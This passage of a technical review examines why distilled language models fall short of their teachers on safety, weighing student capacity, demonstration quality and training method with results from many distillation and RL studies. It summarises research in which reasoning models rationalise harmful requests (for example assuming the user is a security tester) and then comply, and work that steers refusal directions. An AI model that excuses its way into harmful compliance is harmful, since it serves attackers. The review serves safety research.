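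They also object that Li and colleagues kept only the problems that both teachers solved. This is a fair way to isolate the effect of the reasoning, but it discards the problems that only the stronger teacher can solve, which a developer would want to use.

For their own test, they took 15 tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks, on which the teachers outscored the students by more than 30 points on average. They kept every correct solution from each teacher and used only students smaller than their teachers. They counted a task as showing a capacity gap if the weaker teacher produced the better student at the smallest student sizes and lost this advantage as the students grew. When they compared a smaller teacher with a larger one, distillation worked on 11 tasks, 8 of which showed a gap. When they compared short solutions with long ones, it worked on 10 tasks,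 only 2 of which did.

Eight out of eleven suggests that the gap is common when teachers differ in size, but most of these results come from single runs with about 100 test questions per task. When Kajitsuka and colleagues repeated four of the tasks with three random seeds, no capacity gap was consistent across the seeds.

On two tasks, sorting words and closing brackets in the right order, one teacher was much better than the other, and its students were as good as the other teacher's or better. The better teacher had also supplied 1.3 to 1.8 times as many correct solutions, and most of its advantage disappeared when both teachers demonstrated the same problems. The extra demonstrations were enough to outweigh any capacity gap.

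Cao, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Learning-Guided Progressive Distillation in Large Language Models*, found that the best teacher for a given student depends on the example. They trained a student with 0.5 billion weights on either the easiest or the hardest fifth of a set of school mathematics problems, and compared three teachers. When trained on the hardest problems, the student scored highest with the largest teacher, which had 7 billion weights, reaching 42.4%. When trained on the easiest, it scored highest with the mid-sized teacher, which had 3 billion, reaching 44.0% against 43.2% with the largest. The differences are small, but a fixed limit on what the student can represent would not obviously favour the strongest teacher on the hardest problems. Their method starts with easy problems and weak teachers and progresses to harder problems and stronger teachers.

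A student can also fall short because its teacher lacks something. In *Knowledge Distillation under Teacher Misspecification*, Hara and Hino (2026) analyse simple networks in which the true task depends on a factor that the teacher cannot capture. They prove that making this factor more important raises the student's error on the task but does not change how well the student imitates the teacher. A student that lacks capacity, by contrast, imitates its teacher poorly. So if a student copies its teacher closely and is still unsafe, it does not need more weights.

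### Adapting the teacher to the student

If the teacher's policy is too far from what the student can represent, a developer can move the teacher closer instead of enlarging the student. In *TeacherGRPO*, Lei, Chen and colleagues (2026) first tried this by training the teacher to match the student's probabilities. On a set of questions about dates, the accuracy of a student with 0.5 billion weights rose from about 30% to 38.5% after its teacher had taken 40 training steps towards it. But by 80 steps the teacher's own accuracy had dropped from 59.2% to 43.8%, because it had started to copy the student's mistakes, and the student's had fallen back to 29.0%.

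TeacherGRPO uses reinforcement learning instead. The teacher writes several solutions to each problem and earns a reward for each, which has three parts:

1. A solution earns more if the teacher's probabilities are close to the student's. At first this counts only the tokens and words on which the two models differ most, and it gradually takes in the rest.
2. Long steps lose reward if both models find them predictable, which discourages padding but spares the steps where the reasoning turns.
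3. A correct final answer earns a fixed bonus.

Another penalty keeps the teacher close to its original policy. After this training, the teacher teaches the student in the usual way.

Across four reasoning tests, the student with 0.5 billion weights averaged 33.1% before distillation, 39.2% after learning from the original teacher and 45.5% after learning from the adapted one. The teacher improved slightly, from 67.9% to 69.4%. When the student learned from written solutions instead of probabilities, which is closer to SFT, adapting the teacher raised the student's average from 37.4% to 41.1%. On two of the tests, adapting the teacher also improved the student more than using a medium-sized assistant did.

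The student's size did not change during the experiment, so the 6.3 points it gained from the adapted teacher must have been within its capacity. It still scored 24 points below that teacher, and the experiment does not show whether a student of its size could close the remaining gap. On a test of competition mathematics, where small models have the most trouble, learning from the adapted teacher's probabilities raised the student's score by only 0.7 points, from 24.8% to 25.5%.

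Lei and colleagues tested their method on reasoning problems with checkable answers, using models of at most 3 billion weights. To use it for safety, a developer would have to replace the bonus for a correct answer with a check that the response is safe. Without that check, a teacher that becomes more like an unsafe student could pick up the student's unsafe responses, much as the first teacher picked up its student's mistakes about dates.

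## The case that the demonstrations are the limit

A student that cannot match its teacher at competition mathematics may still be capable enough to behave safely. To refuse a request for stolen card details, a model has to recognise that the request is harmful and write a short refusal, and models with a few billion weights can do both. If the student is capable enough, the safe policy already lies in Π, and the student falls short because the demonstrations do not distinguish that policy from others that fit them.

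The clearest evidence comes from models that used to be safe. *Self-Jailbreaking* (Yong and Bach, 2026) compared nine reasoning models with the models they were trained from. The starting models gave harmful answers to fewer than 5% of 313 harmful prompts. After further training on mathematics, science or code, they gave harmful answers to between 60% and 95%. One of the reasoning models, s1.1-7B, is Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct after training on 1,000 reasoning problems. The two share an architecture, which can therefore represent a model that refuses almost every harmful prompt, so a lack of capacity doesn't explain s1.1-7B's harmful answers. Three of the reasoning models were also asked only to label the same prompts as safe or unsafe. They got 95% to 99% right, so ignorance of what is harmful doesn't explain their harmful answers either.

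### What a number of demonstrations can guarantee

If Π contains the teacher's policy, theory limits how far from it a student can end up. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, prove that the policy $\pi_n$ that best fits $n$ demonstrations satisfies

$$D^2(\pi_T, \pi_n) \le \frac{2\log(|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}$$

with probability at least $1-\delta$. As before, $|\Pi|$ is the number of policies in the family and $D^2$ is the squared Hellinger distance between two policies, from 0 for full agreement to 2. If the teacher always gives one particular refusal and the student gives that refusal 99% of the time, the squared distance is about 0.01.

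The length of the response does not appear in the bound. Older analyses counted the student's errors token by token and then allowed for one wrong token leading to others, since the student would then be continuing a text that the teacher never wrote. This made their guarantees weaken in proportion to the length. Foster and colleagues instead ask whether the student departs from the teacher anywhere in the response. If the teacher has one fixed response to each prompt, the two texts are identical up to the first departure, so the chance of a departure is the same whichever model is writing. Length can still matter indirectly, because $\log|\Pi|$ would grow with it if a model used separate weights at every position, but language models use the same weights throughout. In experiments with a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, longer episodes did not make the student do worse for a given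 number of demonstrations. The results with language models were similar but less clear.

A small distance also means a small loss of safety. If the teacher never varies its response, the student's share of safe responses can fall below the teacher's by at most four times the squared distance $D^2$, which is 4 percentage points when $D^2 = 0.01$. If the teacher's responses vary, the bound has an extra term, $\sqrt{6\sigma^2 D^2}$, where $\sigma^2$ is no larger than the variance in the teacher's safety. That variance is about 0.001 for a teacher whose responses are safe 99.9% of the time, however much its wording changes, so the extra term is less than 1 percentage point at the same distance.

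The difficulty is that $|\Pi|$ is large. Suppose training can change a million 16-bit weights, as in a small adapter. Those weights have $2^{16{,}000{,}000}$ possible settings, so $\log|\Pi|$ is about 11 million. The table leaves out $\delta$, which makes its numbers slightly too favorable.

| What training chooses among | $\log\lvert\Pi\rvert$ | Bound from 1,000 demonstrations | Demonstrations needed for a bound of 0.01 |
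|---|---|---|---|
| All settings of a million 16-bit weights | 11 million | 22,000 | 2.2 billion |
| All settings of one kilobyte | 5,500 | 11 | 1.1 million |
| 150 policies | 5 | 0.01 | 1,000 |

Since the squared distance cannot exceed 2, a bound of 22,000 guarantees nothing. A bound of 0.01 from 1,000 demonstrations requires no more than about 150 candidate policies, and no more than 7 for the guarantee to hold with 95% confidence.

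In practice, 1,000 demonstrations may still be enough, because the bound treats every policy in Π as equally plausible, while fine-tuning starts from particular weights and usually stays close to them. But 1,000 demonstrations cannot pick one policy out of $2^{16{,}000{,}000}$, so if they are enough, pretraining and any earlier fine-tuning must already have ruled out nearly all of those policies.

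### How much earlier training has settled

The idea that a model already has most of the abilities it needs before fine-tuning goes back at least to LIMA (2023), which fine-tuned a model with 65 billion weights on 1,000 carefully chosen examples. The model performed about as well as models trained on far more. The paper explained this with the superficial alignment hypothesis, which holds that a model gets almost all of its knowledge and abilities from pretraining, and that later training mainly teaches it which style of response to use.

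The hypothesis was too vague to test properly because nobody had said how to measure what later training adds. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) proposes using the length of the shortest program that reaches a given score on a task as the measure. Under this measure, the hypothesis is that the shortest program is much shorter when it can call on the pretrained model. For mathematical reasoning, translation and following instructions, programs of a few kilobytes could be enough to get strong performance from a pretrained model.

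The same experiments also followed models through training, with results less favourable to a simple version of the hypothesis. After pretraining alone, models could reach strong performance, but this often took a program of megabytes or even gigabytes. Post-training, the further training that turns a raw model into an assistant, reduced this to less than a kilobyte. The number of demonstrations a student needs may therefore depend heavily on whether it has already had post-training. However, none of the three tasks was a safety task, and the table shows that a kilobyte still leaves far too many candidates for 1,000 demonstrations to guarantee anything. A bound of 0.01 would require earlier training to have left only about 7 bits undecided.

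Research on refusal suggests that safety demonstrations might have very little to settle. Arditi and colleagues found in 2024 that refusal in chat models depends largely on a single direction in their activations, the internal numbers a model computes at each token. Adding a vector in this direction makes a model refuse even harmless requests. If one vector controls refusal, demonstrations have to teach a student when to refuse but not how to do it.

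Later work by Yong and Bach complicates this picture. It builds on a finding that models represent the harmfulness of a request and the decision to refuse it along separate directions. They tracked both as s1.1-7B reasoned its way towards a harmful answer. Given a request for a plan to steal card details from a shop's customers, the model first notes that this is a serious crime, then supposes that the user may be a security professional testing defences, and then writes the plan. Across 102 cases, a sentence making this kind of excuse raised the measure of compliance by 3.1 on average and lowered the measure of perceived harmfulness by 2.9. When the researchers had the model rewrite the sentence until it no longer made an excuse, both measures barely changed.

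Pushing the activations back towards "harmful" just after the excuse also brought back refusals, and a stronger push brought back more. Because this changed none of the model's weights, it is good evidence that the student's weights could support a refusal even partway through the reasoning. It also suggests that demonstrations of refusal alone may leave something out, because the model went wrong earlier, when it judged the request.

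### Students taught by an improved copy of themselves

If the demonstrations are the limit, a student should match any teacher inside its family once it has enough of them. The experiments in which Zhang and colleagues had an improved copy of the student teach a fresh one bear this out. They covered three tasks:

- In Countdown, the model has to combine given numbers to reach a target. From 8, 3, 2 and 1 it can make 24 as 8 × 3 × (2 − 1).
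- GSM8K is a set of school word problems.
- DeepScaleR is a set of 40,000 mathematics problems, and the researchers tested the students it trained on competition questions.

SFT was enough to match the teacher on all three, and on-policy distillation was neither better nor faster. The Countdown student also kept up with its teacher on puzzles with larger numbers than any in training, and the GSM8K student lost at most half a point on a broad knowledge test.

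The GSM8K student that fell short after learning from DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp also lost more than 2 points on the knowledge test. The Countdown student also fell well short after learning from outside demonstrations, but those were reference solutions, not another model's responses. DeepScaleR had no such comparison. Only the GSM8K experiment therefore compares a teacher from inside the family with a stronger model from outside it.

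But those two GSM8K teachers differ in more than whether the student's family contains them. DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp has a different training history and its own style of solving problems. The other teacher started as a copy of the student, and its reinforcement learning included a small penalty for drifting from that starting point, so its solutions probably read much like the student's own. The student may therefore have fallen short because DeepSeek's solutions were bad training data for it, even if its family was large enough. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that an outside teacher's data "may be poorly suited for the target student class."

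Another of their experiments shows how much the choice of teacher matters, even between teachers of the same size. They used on-policy distillation to train the same student, with 1.5 billion weights, separately with two teachers of 7 billion weights each. The student's average on two competition tests rose from 25.0% to 32.8% with one teacher but only to 27.1% with the other.

A cleaner test would use a teacher with the same architecture as the student but a different training history. The student would then be able to represent the teacher exactly, so any shortfall would come from the demonstrations or the training.

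The realizable experiments also don't show how few demonstrations SFT needs. On Countdown, the student trained for 3,200 steps on at least 16 solutions per step, or at least 51,200 demonstrations in total. The experiments show that SFT works when the family contains the teacher and demonstrations are plentiful.

### Safety from a thousand examples or fewer

Experiments on safety training have used much smaller sets. Wang, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *STAR-1*, built a set of 1,000 demonstrations for reasoning models, and most of the work was filtering. They collected 529,816 harmful instructions from 18 sources and removed duplicates, which left 40,961. GPT-4o sorted these into eight categories, such as privacy and self-harm. DeepSeek-R1 then wrote a chain of thought and an answer for each instruction, given a written policy for its category. GPT-4o graded the results on safety, on whether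 they applied only the relevant rules, and on the soundness of the reasoning. Only 2,368 got full marks on all three. The researchers then removed examples from the most common sources and categories until 1,000 remained.

They compared this set with SafeChain, an earlier set of 40,000 safety demonstrations that also include reasoning but don't cite explicit rules. The students were two models that had learned to reason from DeepSeek-R1's responses. The table shows the average share of safe responses on four tests with a total of 1,033 prompts.

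| Demonstrations | Student with 1.5 billion weights | Student with 7 billion weights |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.8% | 45.4% |
| SafeChain, 1,000 at random | 66.1% | 67.1% |
| SafeChain, all 40,000 | 71.3% | 70.6% |
| STAR-1, 1,000 with lower grades | 76.0% | 83.9% |
| STAR-1, 1,000 with top grades | 90.3% | 93.3% |

Training on forty times as many SafeChain demonstrations raised the smaller student's score by 5.2 points and the larger's by 3.5. Replacing 1,000 SafeChain demonstrations with 1,000 from STAR-1 raised the scores by 24.2 and 26.2 points. The same students, with the same weights to train, then scored over 90% on the same tests (last row). Limited capacity therefore can't explain why both levelled off at about 71% with SafeChain, though the SafeChain rows alone might suggest it. Anthropic's results with Claude Sonnet 4 also depended on the content of the demonstrations.

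The student's size made less difference than the content of the demonstrations. Wang and colleagues also trained students with 8, 14 and 32 billion weights on STAR-1, and the largest reached 96.1%, only 5.8 points above a student with about a twentieth of its weights.

Safety training lowered the 7-billion-weight student's average on five reasoning tests from 60.4% to 57.4%, though the largest student's average rose slightly. Some students also began to refuse harmless requests that sounded dangerous. This looks like a gap in the demonstrations, which all responded to harmful instructions, so Wang and colleagues wrote harmless variants of those instructions and added 915 of them with helpful answers. On a test of such borderline requests, the share that two students did not wrongly refuse rose from 68.9% to 78.1%. But their safety score fell from 94.0% to 90.3%, so the added examples made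 them refuse less overall without making them much better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones.

Yong and Bach needed even fewer demonstrations. They mixed 50 examples from STAR-1 into the 1,000 reasoning problems behind s1.1-7B and repeated its training from the same starting model. The new model refused more than 95% of harmful requests and reasoned as well as the original. A model of this size therefore did not have to give up refusing in order to reason well, which answers a possible objection to the argument from s1.1-7B's starting weights.

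Fifty examples were probably enough because the starting model already refused harmful requests. The examples only had to preserve that behaviour during other training, which is easier than teaching it to a model that lacks it. They did not remove the underlying fault. About 37% of the new model's safe responses still contained an excuse for the request somewhere in the reasoning, even though the model refused. Yong and Bach found that the training had made the model less compliant overall.

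In *SafeSteer*, Li, An and colleagues (2026) trained a model for safety without written demonstrations or a stronger model. They found the refusal direction by comparing the model's activations on 160 harmful and 160 harmless instructions. Adding this direction at one layer turned a copy of the model into a teacher that refuses everything. The original model then learned from this teacher by on-policy distillation on 100 harmful prompts. A student that copied the teacher fully would refuse harmless requests too, so they compared the two models' probabilities for only 50 tokens, such as those for "illegal" and "harmful".

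Averaged over seven safety tests, the share of harmful prompts that got an unsafe response changed as follows:

| Model | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 4.59% | 1.48% |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 2.87% | 0.91% |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 5.26% | 4.06% |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 3.75% | 3.54% |

General ability hardly changed in any of them. The rival methods trained on either all or 40% of the dataset these 100 prompts came from, and none matched these results on the Qwen models.

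This is weaker evidence than the figure of 100 suggests. All four models had already had safety training and responded safely about 95% of the time or more, and the gains for the Llama models were small. Li, An and colleagues say their method needs a model that can already refuse, which excludes one that has only been pretrained. The result therefore supports the narrower claim that a model that is already nearly safe needs little data to become safer.

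They also tried choosing the 50 tokens from the responses of the unmodified Llama-3-8B-Instruct instead of the teacher's, which gave the student the wrong training signal. Most of the tokens were formatting, and the student learned to insert paragraph breaks where it should have refused. On one test, its rate of unsafe responses rose from 1% to 75%. A small amount of data can evidently make these models much safer or much less safe.

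Nearly all of these tests count refusals of openly harmful requests, so they provide little evidence about safety on unseen kinds of task, such as managing someone's files.

### The same data with a different student

Jia, Baracaldo and Liu (2025), in *Beyond SFT*, found that a good set of demonstrations helped one student much more than another. If content is what matters, it ought to help any student whose family is large enough. They trained two models on STAR-1 and measured their safety on adversarial questions, on a scale from 0 to 1. A model with 7 billion weights that had learned from DeepSeek-R1 gained 0.39, rising from 0.37 to 0.76. Granite-4.0-Tiny-Preview, an IBM model, gained 0.02. Granite started out safer, which left it less room to improve, but it also finished behind the other model.

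Unlike a standard transformer, Granite combines transformer layers with Mamba layers, which process text differently. One could therefore argue that its family lacks the policy that STAR-1 demonstrates. Jia and colleagues prefer an explanation based on the data. DeepSeek-R1 wrote the STAR-1 responses, and the first model had already learned that style from DeepSeek-R1. To check this explanation, they took the 60% of tokens in each demonstration to which a model assigned the lowest probability and averaged how unlikely those tokens were. The average was higher for Granite than for the first model.

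That measurement fits their explanation but does not rule out the other one, since a model might also assign a text low probability because it cannot represent the policy behind it. Their reinforcement learning results are stronger evidence. Using the same prompts, but rewarding Granite for its own safe responses, they got a model that was safer than the SFT model in most categories of harm. Granite could therefore represent a safer policy than the one it learned from the demonstrations. It is harder to say whether the problem was those demonstrations or SFT as a method, because reinforcement learning changed both at once. Running SFT on demonstrations written by a safe Granite model would separate these two possible causes.

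SafeChain did worse than STAR-1 in these experiments too. It left the DeepSeek-trained model unchanged at 0.37 and lowered Qwen3-8B from 0.73 to 0.49. Wang and colleagues had found a substantial gain from SafeChain with the same 7-billion-weight student, so the size of its effect seems to depend on the test or on details of training, such as the number of passes through the data (Jia and colleagues made only one). The drop for Qwen3-8B is hard to explain by a lack of capacity, since that model scored 0.73 before training on SafeChain.

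The reply to the objection is that demonstrations have to suit the student. A comparison in *STAR-1* supports this well. Wang and colleagues trained reasoning models and ordinary chat models on two versions of their data, one with the chain of thought and one with only the answers.

| Student | Before | With reasoning | Answers alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning model, Qwen 7B | 45.4% | 93.3% | 79.2% |
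| Chat model, Qwen 7B | 80.7% | 93.8% | 97.5% |
| Reasoning model, Llama 8B | 55.7% | 94.6% | 89.5% |
| Chat model, Llama 8B | 85.0% | 91.4% | 97.7% |

The reasoning models did better when the demonstrations included the reasoning, and the chat models did better without it. The two Qwen models have the same architecture and size, so they have the same policy family when all their weights can change. Only their earlier training differed, and that difference reversed which demonstrations worked best.

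A result from robotics shows that a teacher can be excellent at a task and still demonstrate it badly. *Learning from an Imitable Teacher* (2026) describes an entry in a competition where a simulated robot arm had to fit letter-shaped pegs into slots. The teacher, a scripted program, almost always succeeded. After seating a peg, it held still for 10 to 15 steps before letting go. The student had no memory and saw only the current image, the positions of its joints and the instruction. In every image from the pause, the demonstrated action was to hold, so the student held until time ran out. One version of the student failed all 240 attempts.

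The team shortened the pauses to at most three steps and made the teacher release the peg as soon as it was in place. They also varied the teacher's movements so that the demonstrations covered small errors like the student's own. With the same network and 6% fewer demonstrations, successes rose from 34 to 61 out of 80. The team made several changes together, so the contribution of each is unknown.

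Strictly speaking, the original problem was representational. The teacher let go after a certain number of steps, and a student without memory cannot count steps, so no setting of its weights could have copied that behaviour. But the student could represent a different policy that completed the task, and the team got it to learn that policy by changing the demonstrations without changing the network.

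Safety demonstrations can have the same flaw when the teacher has information that the student lacks. DeepSeek-R1 was given the written safety policy when it produced the STAR-1 responses, but the students were not. However, its chains of thought cite the rules that apply, so the demonstrations contain the missing information. This may partly explain why the reasoning models lost so much when Wang and colleagues removed the chains of thought.

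## The case that the training method is the limit

A student can fail to learn a safe policy even if its family contains one and the demonstrations are good enough to identify it. Training starts from particular weights and moves in small steps, so the result depends on the starting model, the training texts and the loss. Some failures go away with more steps, as with the score of 0.79 in the toy example. Others persist because the training signal is missing or misleading, or because the student loses reasoning habits it needs.

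### Behaviour that a model never produces

Reinforcement learning is the clearest example of a training method that can lose its signal. The model writes several attempts at a problem, a checker scores them, and training makes the better attempts more likely. In GRPO, a common version, an attempt's advantage is its reward minus the average reward of its group. If one attempt in eight succeeds, it gets an advantage of 0.875 and each failure gets −0.125. If all eight fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the group.

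When a model rarely refuses harmful requests, a demonstrated refusal changes it much more than one of its own attempts does on average. Suppose the model refuses a harmful request with probability $p$ and otherwise complies, and that $p$ is a logistic function of a score $z$ that training adjusts. If a refusal earns a reward of 1 and compliance earns 0, the expected reward is $p$, and its slope in $z$ is $p(1-p)$. SFT on a teacher's refusal instead raises $\log p$, whose slope in $z$ is $1-p$. At $p = 0.001$, the first slope is about 0.001 and the second is 0.999, so the gradient from one demonstration is about a thousand times as large as the average gradient from one of the model's own attempts. This ratio grows as refusals get rarer.

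When $p = 0$, reinforcement learning has no correct answers to reinforce. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey, cites a proof that no algorithm in this family can make progress if the starting model never gives a correct answer. *When Is Compositional Reasoning Learnable from Verifiable Rewards?* (2026) cites a more general result, that reinforcement learning often needs a starting model that already covers the desired behaviour well.

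How rare a behavior can be before reinforcement learning fails to pick it up depends on the training budget. Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues (2026), in *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*, trained small language models from scratch on 9 million text games. In a typical game a key opens a chest four times in five, but in a few games the lock has changed and only a hammer works. After two failures with the key, switching to the hammer is the better bet. The researchers varied how often the games showed this switch, then trained the models further with reinforcement learning. Nine of 10 runs with small groups learned the switch when it appeared in 1 of 23 such decisions, but none of 90 runs did when it appeared in 1 of 232 or fewer. In those 90 runs, the models lost between a quarter and a half of the little probability they had given the hammer, because the key still won most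 games and earned most of the reward.

The expected number of successful groups in a run, computed before training, predicted which runs would learn the switch. A group succeeds if at least one of its attempts switches and wins. If each attempt does so with probability $p$, a group of $N$ attempts succeeds with probability $1-(1-p)^N$, and adding this up over all the groups gives the expected number. Runs with an expected count of about 10 had a one-in-ten chance of learning the switch, those with 35 had even odds, and those with 80 had a nine-in-ten chance. With four or eight times the budget, 15 of 20 runs learned a switch that none had learned before, close to the predicted 15.1.

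In a safety training run with 12,800 groups of eight attempts at harmful requests, a model that refuses once in 1,000 attempts would produce about 102 groups containing a refusal, while one that refuses once in 100,000 would produce about one. That hundredfold difference would carry over to a large chatbot, but the threshold of 35 would not, since it shifted with the learning rate and model size even in these experiments.

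The behaviour only has to appear on some kinds of problem. Runs that learned the switch usually learned it for all nine pairs of tools and obstacles at once. In one run the model never tried the alternative tool on one of the obstacles, yet its probability of switching there rose by 93 percentage points. Training on its own attempts might likewise teach a model that already refuses some kinds of harmful request to refuse kinds it has always helped with.

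### One attempt against many

If reinforcement learning only strengthens what a model already does, the trained model should solve few problems that the starting model could not solve with enough attempts. Yue, Chen and colleagues tested this in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) using pass@k, which counts a problem as solved if any of $k$ attempts is correct. A problem that a model solves in 1% of attempts adds 0.01 to its score at $k = 1$ and 0.92 at $k = 256$.

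Reinforcement learning raised pass@1 in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning, but the starting models overtook the trained ones as $k$ grew into the tens or hundreds. On one set of problems, a starting model with 32 billion weights led its trained version by about 9% at $k = 128$. Because lucky guesses can inflate such figures, the researchers read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems. The starting model had produced at least one sound solution to most of these problems.

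Distillation gave a different result. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, which is Qwen2.5-Math-7B trained on long solutions written by DeepSeek-R1, scored well above its starting model across the whole range of $k$, while a version of Qwen2.5-Math-7B trained by reinforcement learning did not. Both trained models have the same architecture and starting weights, so the architecture can represent a policy that solves more problems, but reinforcement learning did not find it. However, Yue and colleagues tested only one distilled model, and they compared released models whose developers had used different training data. Reinforcement learning might have produced a stronger model with a better choice of problems.

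Replies in 2026 mostly accept the measurements and argue about what they mean. *What Broke & Why* (2026) found the same crossing with Qwen3-14B, where reinforcement learning raised pass@1 by 2.1 points and lowered pass@64 from 0.667 to 0.633. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) concludes that such training changes a model's final output probabilities but not how it internally represents arithmetic errors.

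*Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) attributes the fall in pass@k to training for too long on problems the model can already solve. If one attempt in eight succeeds, pass@256 is already within about $10^{-15}$ of 1. More training on that problem cannot meaningfully raise pass@256, but it keeps concentrating probability on the solutions the model already produces most often. Between the fifth and twentieth passes through the training data, average pass@1 on two hard tests rose only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%.

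Despite that decline, they also found that some problems the starting model had failed in all 256 attempts became solvable early in training, though more problems went from solvable to unsolvable. When they trained only on problems with no success in eight attempts, pass@256 on difficult tests rose above the starting model's. When all eight attempts fail, there is no success to reinforce, but a method that penalises failures outright can make them less likely, which leaves more probability for answers the model has hardly tried.

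*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) describes another way to reach new solutions. A long solution succeeds only if every step does. If each of ten steps succeeds 50% of the time, the whole solution succeeds about 0.1% of the time. If practice on easier problems raises each step to 90%, the whole solution succeeds about 35% of the time. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) similarly argues for ordering problems by difficulty, measured by what each model can solve in many attempts. So the starting model limits reinforcement learning, but the limit can move during training if the problems are well chosen.

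Distillation does not always beat reinforcement learning either. In *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning*, Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues (2026) trained fairly small models on the same questions, either by reinforcement learning or by SFT on a teacher's solutions. Distillation gave lower accuracy in every case except Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which is also the starting model in Yue and colleagues' distillation result. Distillation still raised pass@k more at high $k$, and distillation followed by reinforcement learning gave the best accuracy, though the researchers could test this combination only on students of up to 3 billion weights. These results fit the idea that demonstrations make the student able to sample new solutions and reinforcement learning then makes those solutions common.

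For safety, the first attempt matters more than the best of many. A model that gives only one safe response in 256 offers almost no protection, and an attacker who can repeat a request needs only one unsafe response. If a model responds safely 99% of the time, the probability that it gets through 64 independent attempts without a failure is $0.99^{64} \approx 0.53$. At 99.9%, the probability is about 0.94. Concentrating probability on a few familiar responses is a drawback in mathematics, but it is close to the goal for refusals, as long as the model already refuses often enough for training to reinforce it.

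### On-policy distillation step by step

On-policy distillation keeps the student's own attempts but replaces the single reward at the end with a teacher's judgement of every token. In its common reverse-KL form, it repeats the following steps:

1. The student writes a response, and the teacher computes its own probability for each token.
2. For each token $y_t$, the training program computes $\Delta_t = \log \pi_T(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) - \log \pi_S(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$.
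3. Training makes tokens with a positive $\Delta_t$ more likely and tokens with a negative $\Delta_t$ less likely.
4. The updated student writes fresh responses, and the cycle starts again.

If the student gave a token probability 0.6 and the teacher gives it 0.06, $\Delta_t$ is −2.3. If the student gave it 0.2 and the teacher gives it 0.4, $\Delta_t$ is 0.69. Every token gets a score, even when the whole response is wrong.

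Piskorz, Berthon and van der Schaar (2026), in *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?*, write both kinds of distillation as one loss:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_{x}\, \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \rho(\cdot \mid x)} \left[ \frac{1}{n} \sum_{t=1}^{n} \mathcal{D}\big(\pi_S(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t}),\, \pi_T(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t})\big) \right].$$

Here $\rho$ is the policy that writes the responses, $n$ is the length of a response, and $\mathcal{D}$ is the forward or reverse KL at one token. Off-policy distillation, which includes SFT on a teacher's responses, sets $\rho = \pi_T$, while on-policy distillation sets $\rho = \pi_S$. The choice of $\rho$ determines which partly written responses the student learns to continue. If the student opens its response to a harmful request with "Sure" 30% of the time and the teacher does so 0.1% of the time, then 1,000 responses include about 300 examples of how to continue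 after "Sure" in on-policy training and about one in SFT.

The price is computation, since the student has to write new responses throughout training while SFT can reuse a fixed set.

### Comparisons that change one thing at a time

Most comparisons of SFT with on-policy methods change the loss, the source of the responses and the learning rate together. Piskorz and colleagues varied each one separately. Their main students had 1 billion parameters and learned from 8-billion-parameter teachers in the same model family, on medical, scientific and arithmetic questions. The best average accuracy was 72% when students trained on their own responses and 73% when they trained on the teacher's.

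The direction of the KL divergence mattered much more. With forward KL, accuracy stayed between 71% and 73% whoever wrote the responses and at both learning rates. With reverse KL it ranged from 35% to 72%. The gradients help to explain this. For a possible next token $v$, the slope of forward KL in the student's score for $v$ is $\pi_S(v) - \pi_T(v)$, which always lies between −1 and 1. For reverse KL it is

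$$\pi_S(v)\left[\log\frac{\pi_S(v)}{\pi_T(v)} - \mathrm{KL}(\pi_S \,\|\, \pi_T)\right],$$

which shrinks to nothing as $\pi_S(v)$ does. Take a choice between two tokens where the teacher gives the right one 0.9 and the student gives it 0.001. The forward slope is −0.899 and the reverse slope is about −0.009, so forward KL pulls the student towards the right token about 100 times harder. When the student instead favours a token that the teacher considers almost impossible, the logarithm becomes very large and the update can be violent.

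How much students forgot depended mainly on the learning rate. At the lower rate, average scores on seven unrelated tests changed by at most 1.3 points, while at the higher rate they fell by 11 to 14 points. Who wrote the responses made only a small difference. Developers often choose on-policy training to prevent forgetting, but in these experiments a lower learning rate was enough to prevent most of it.

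After practising Countdown with three numbers, students trained on-policy, from their own responses, scored 10 to 15 points higher on harder puzzles with four numbers than students trained off-policy. This lead did not reliably last through later reinforcement learning, and some of the best final models came from off-policy students that had started near 0% on the harder puzzles.

The experiments covered students with at most 1.5 billion weights and mostly short responses of about 100 tokens. In one comparison with responses of about 600 tokens, on-policy training with reverse KL gave the best result, but the researchers ran each condition only once. Still, the main finding agrees with that of Zhang and colleagues, who saw no advantage for on-policy distillation over SFT when an improved copy of a student taught a fresh one. Whether the responses come from the teacher or the student seems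 to matter less than the loss and the learning rate, at least when the two models are closely related.

*Understanding Off- vs On-Policy Distillation* (Di, Li et al., 2026) gives a theoretical reason why reverse KL is more fragile than forward KL. With several teachers, forward KL leads to the arithmetic average of their probabilities, and reverse KL leads to a normalised geometric average. If one teacher gives a correct response a probability of 80% and another gives it 0.01%, the result is about 40% under forward KL and about 2% under reverse KL. A single badly mistaken teacher can therefore nearly eliminate a correct response under reverse KL.

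### When the teacher's signal stops helping

A teacher that differs a great deal from its student can give feedback that no longer separates good attempts from bad ones. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying On-Policy Distillation*, measured this with a quantity they call informativeness:

$$\mathcal{I} = \mathbb{E}\big[\bar\Delta \mid \text{correct}\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[\bar\Delta \mid \text{incorrect}\big],$$

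where $\bar\Delta$ is the average of $\Delta_t$ over one of the student's responses. If the teacher's scores average −0.3 on correct responses and −0.2 on incorrect ones, $\mathcal{I}$ is −0.1, and training favours the wrong answers.

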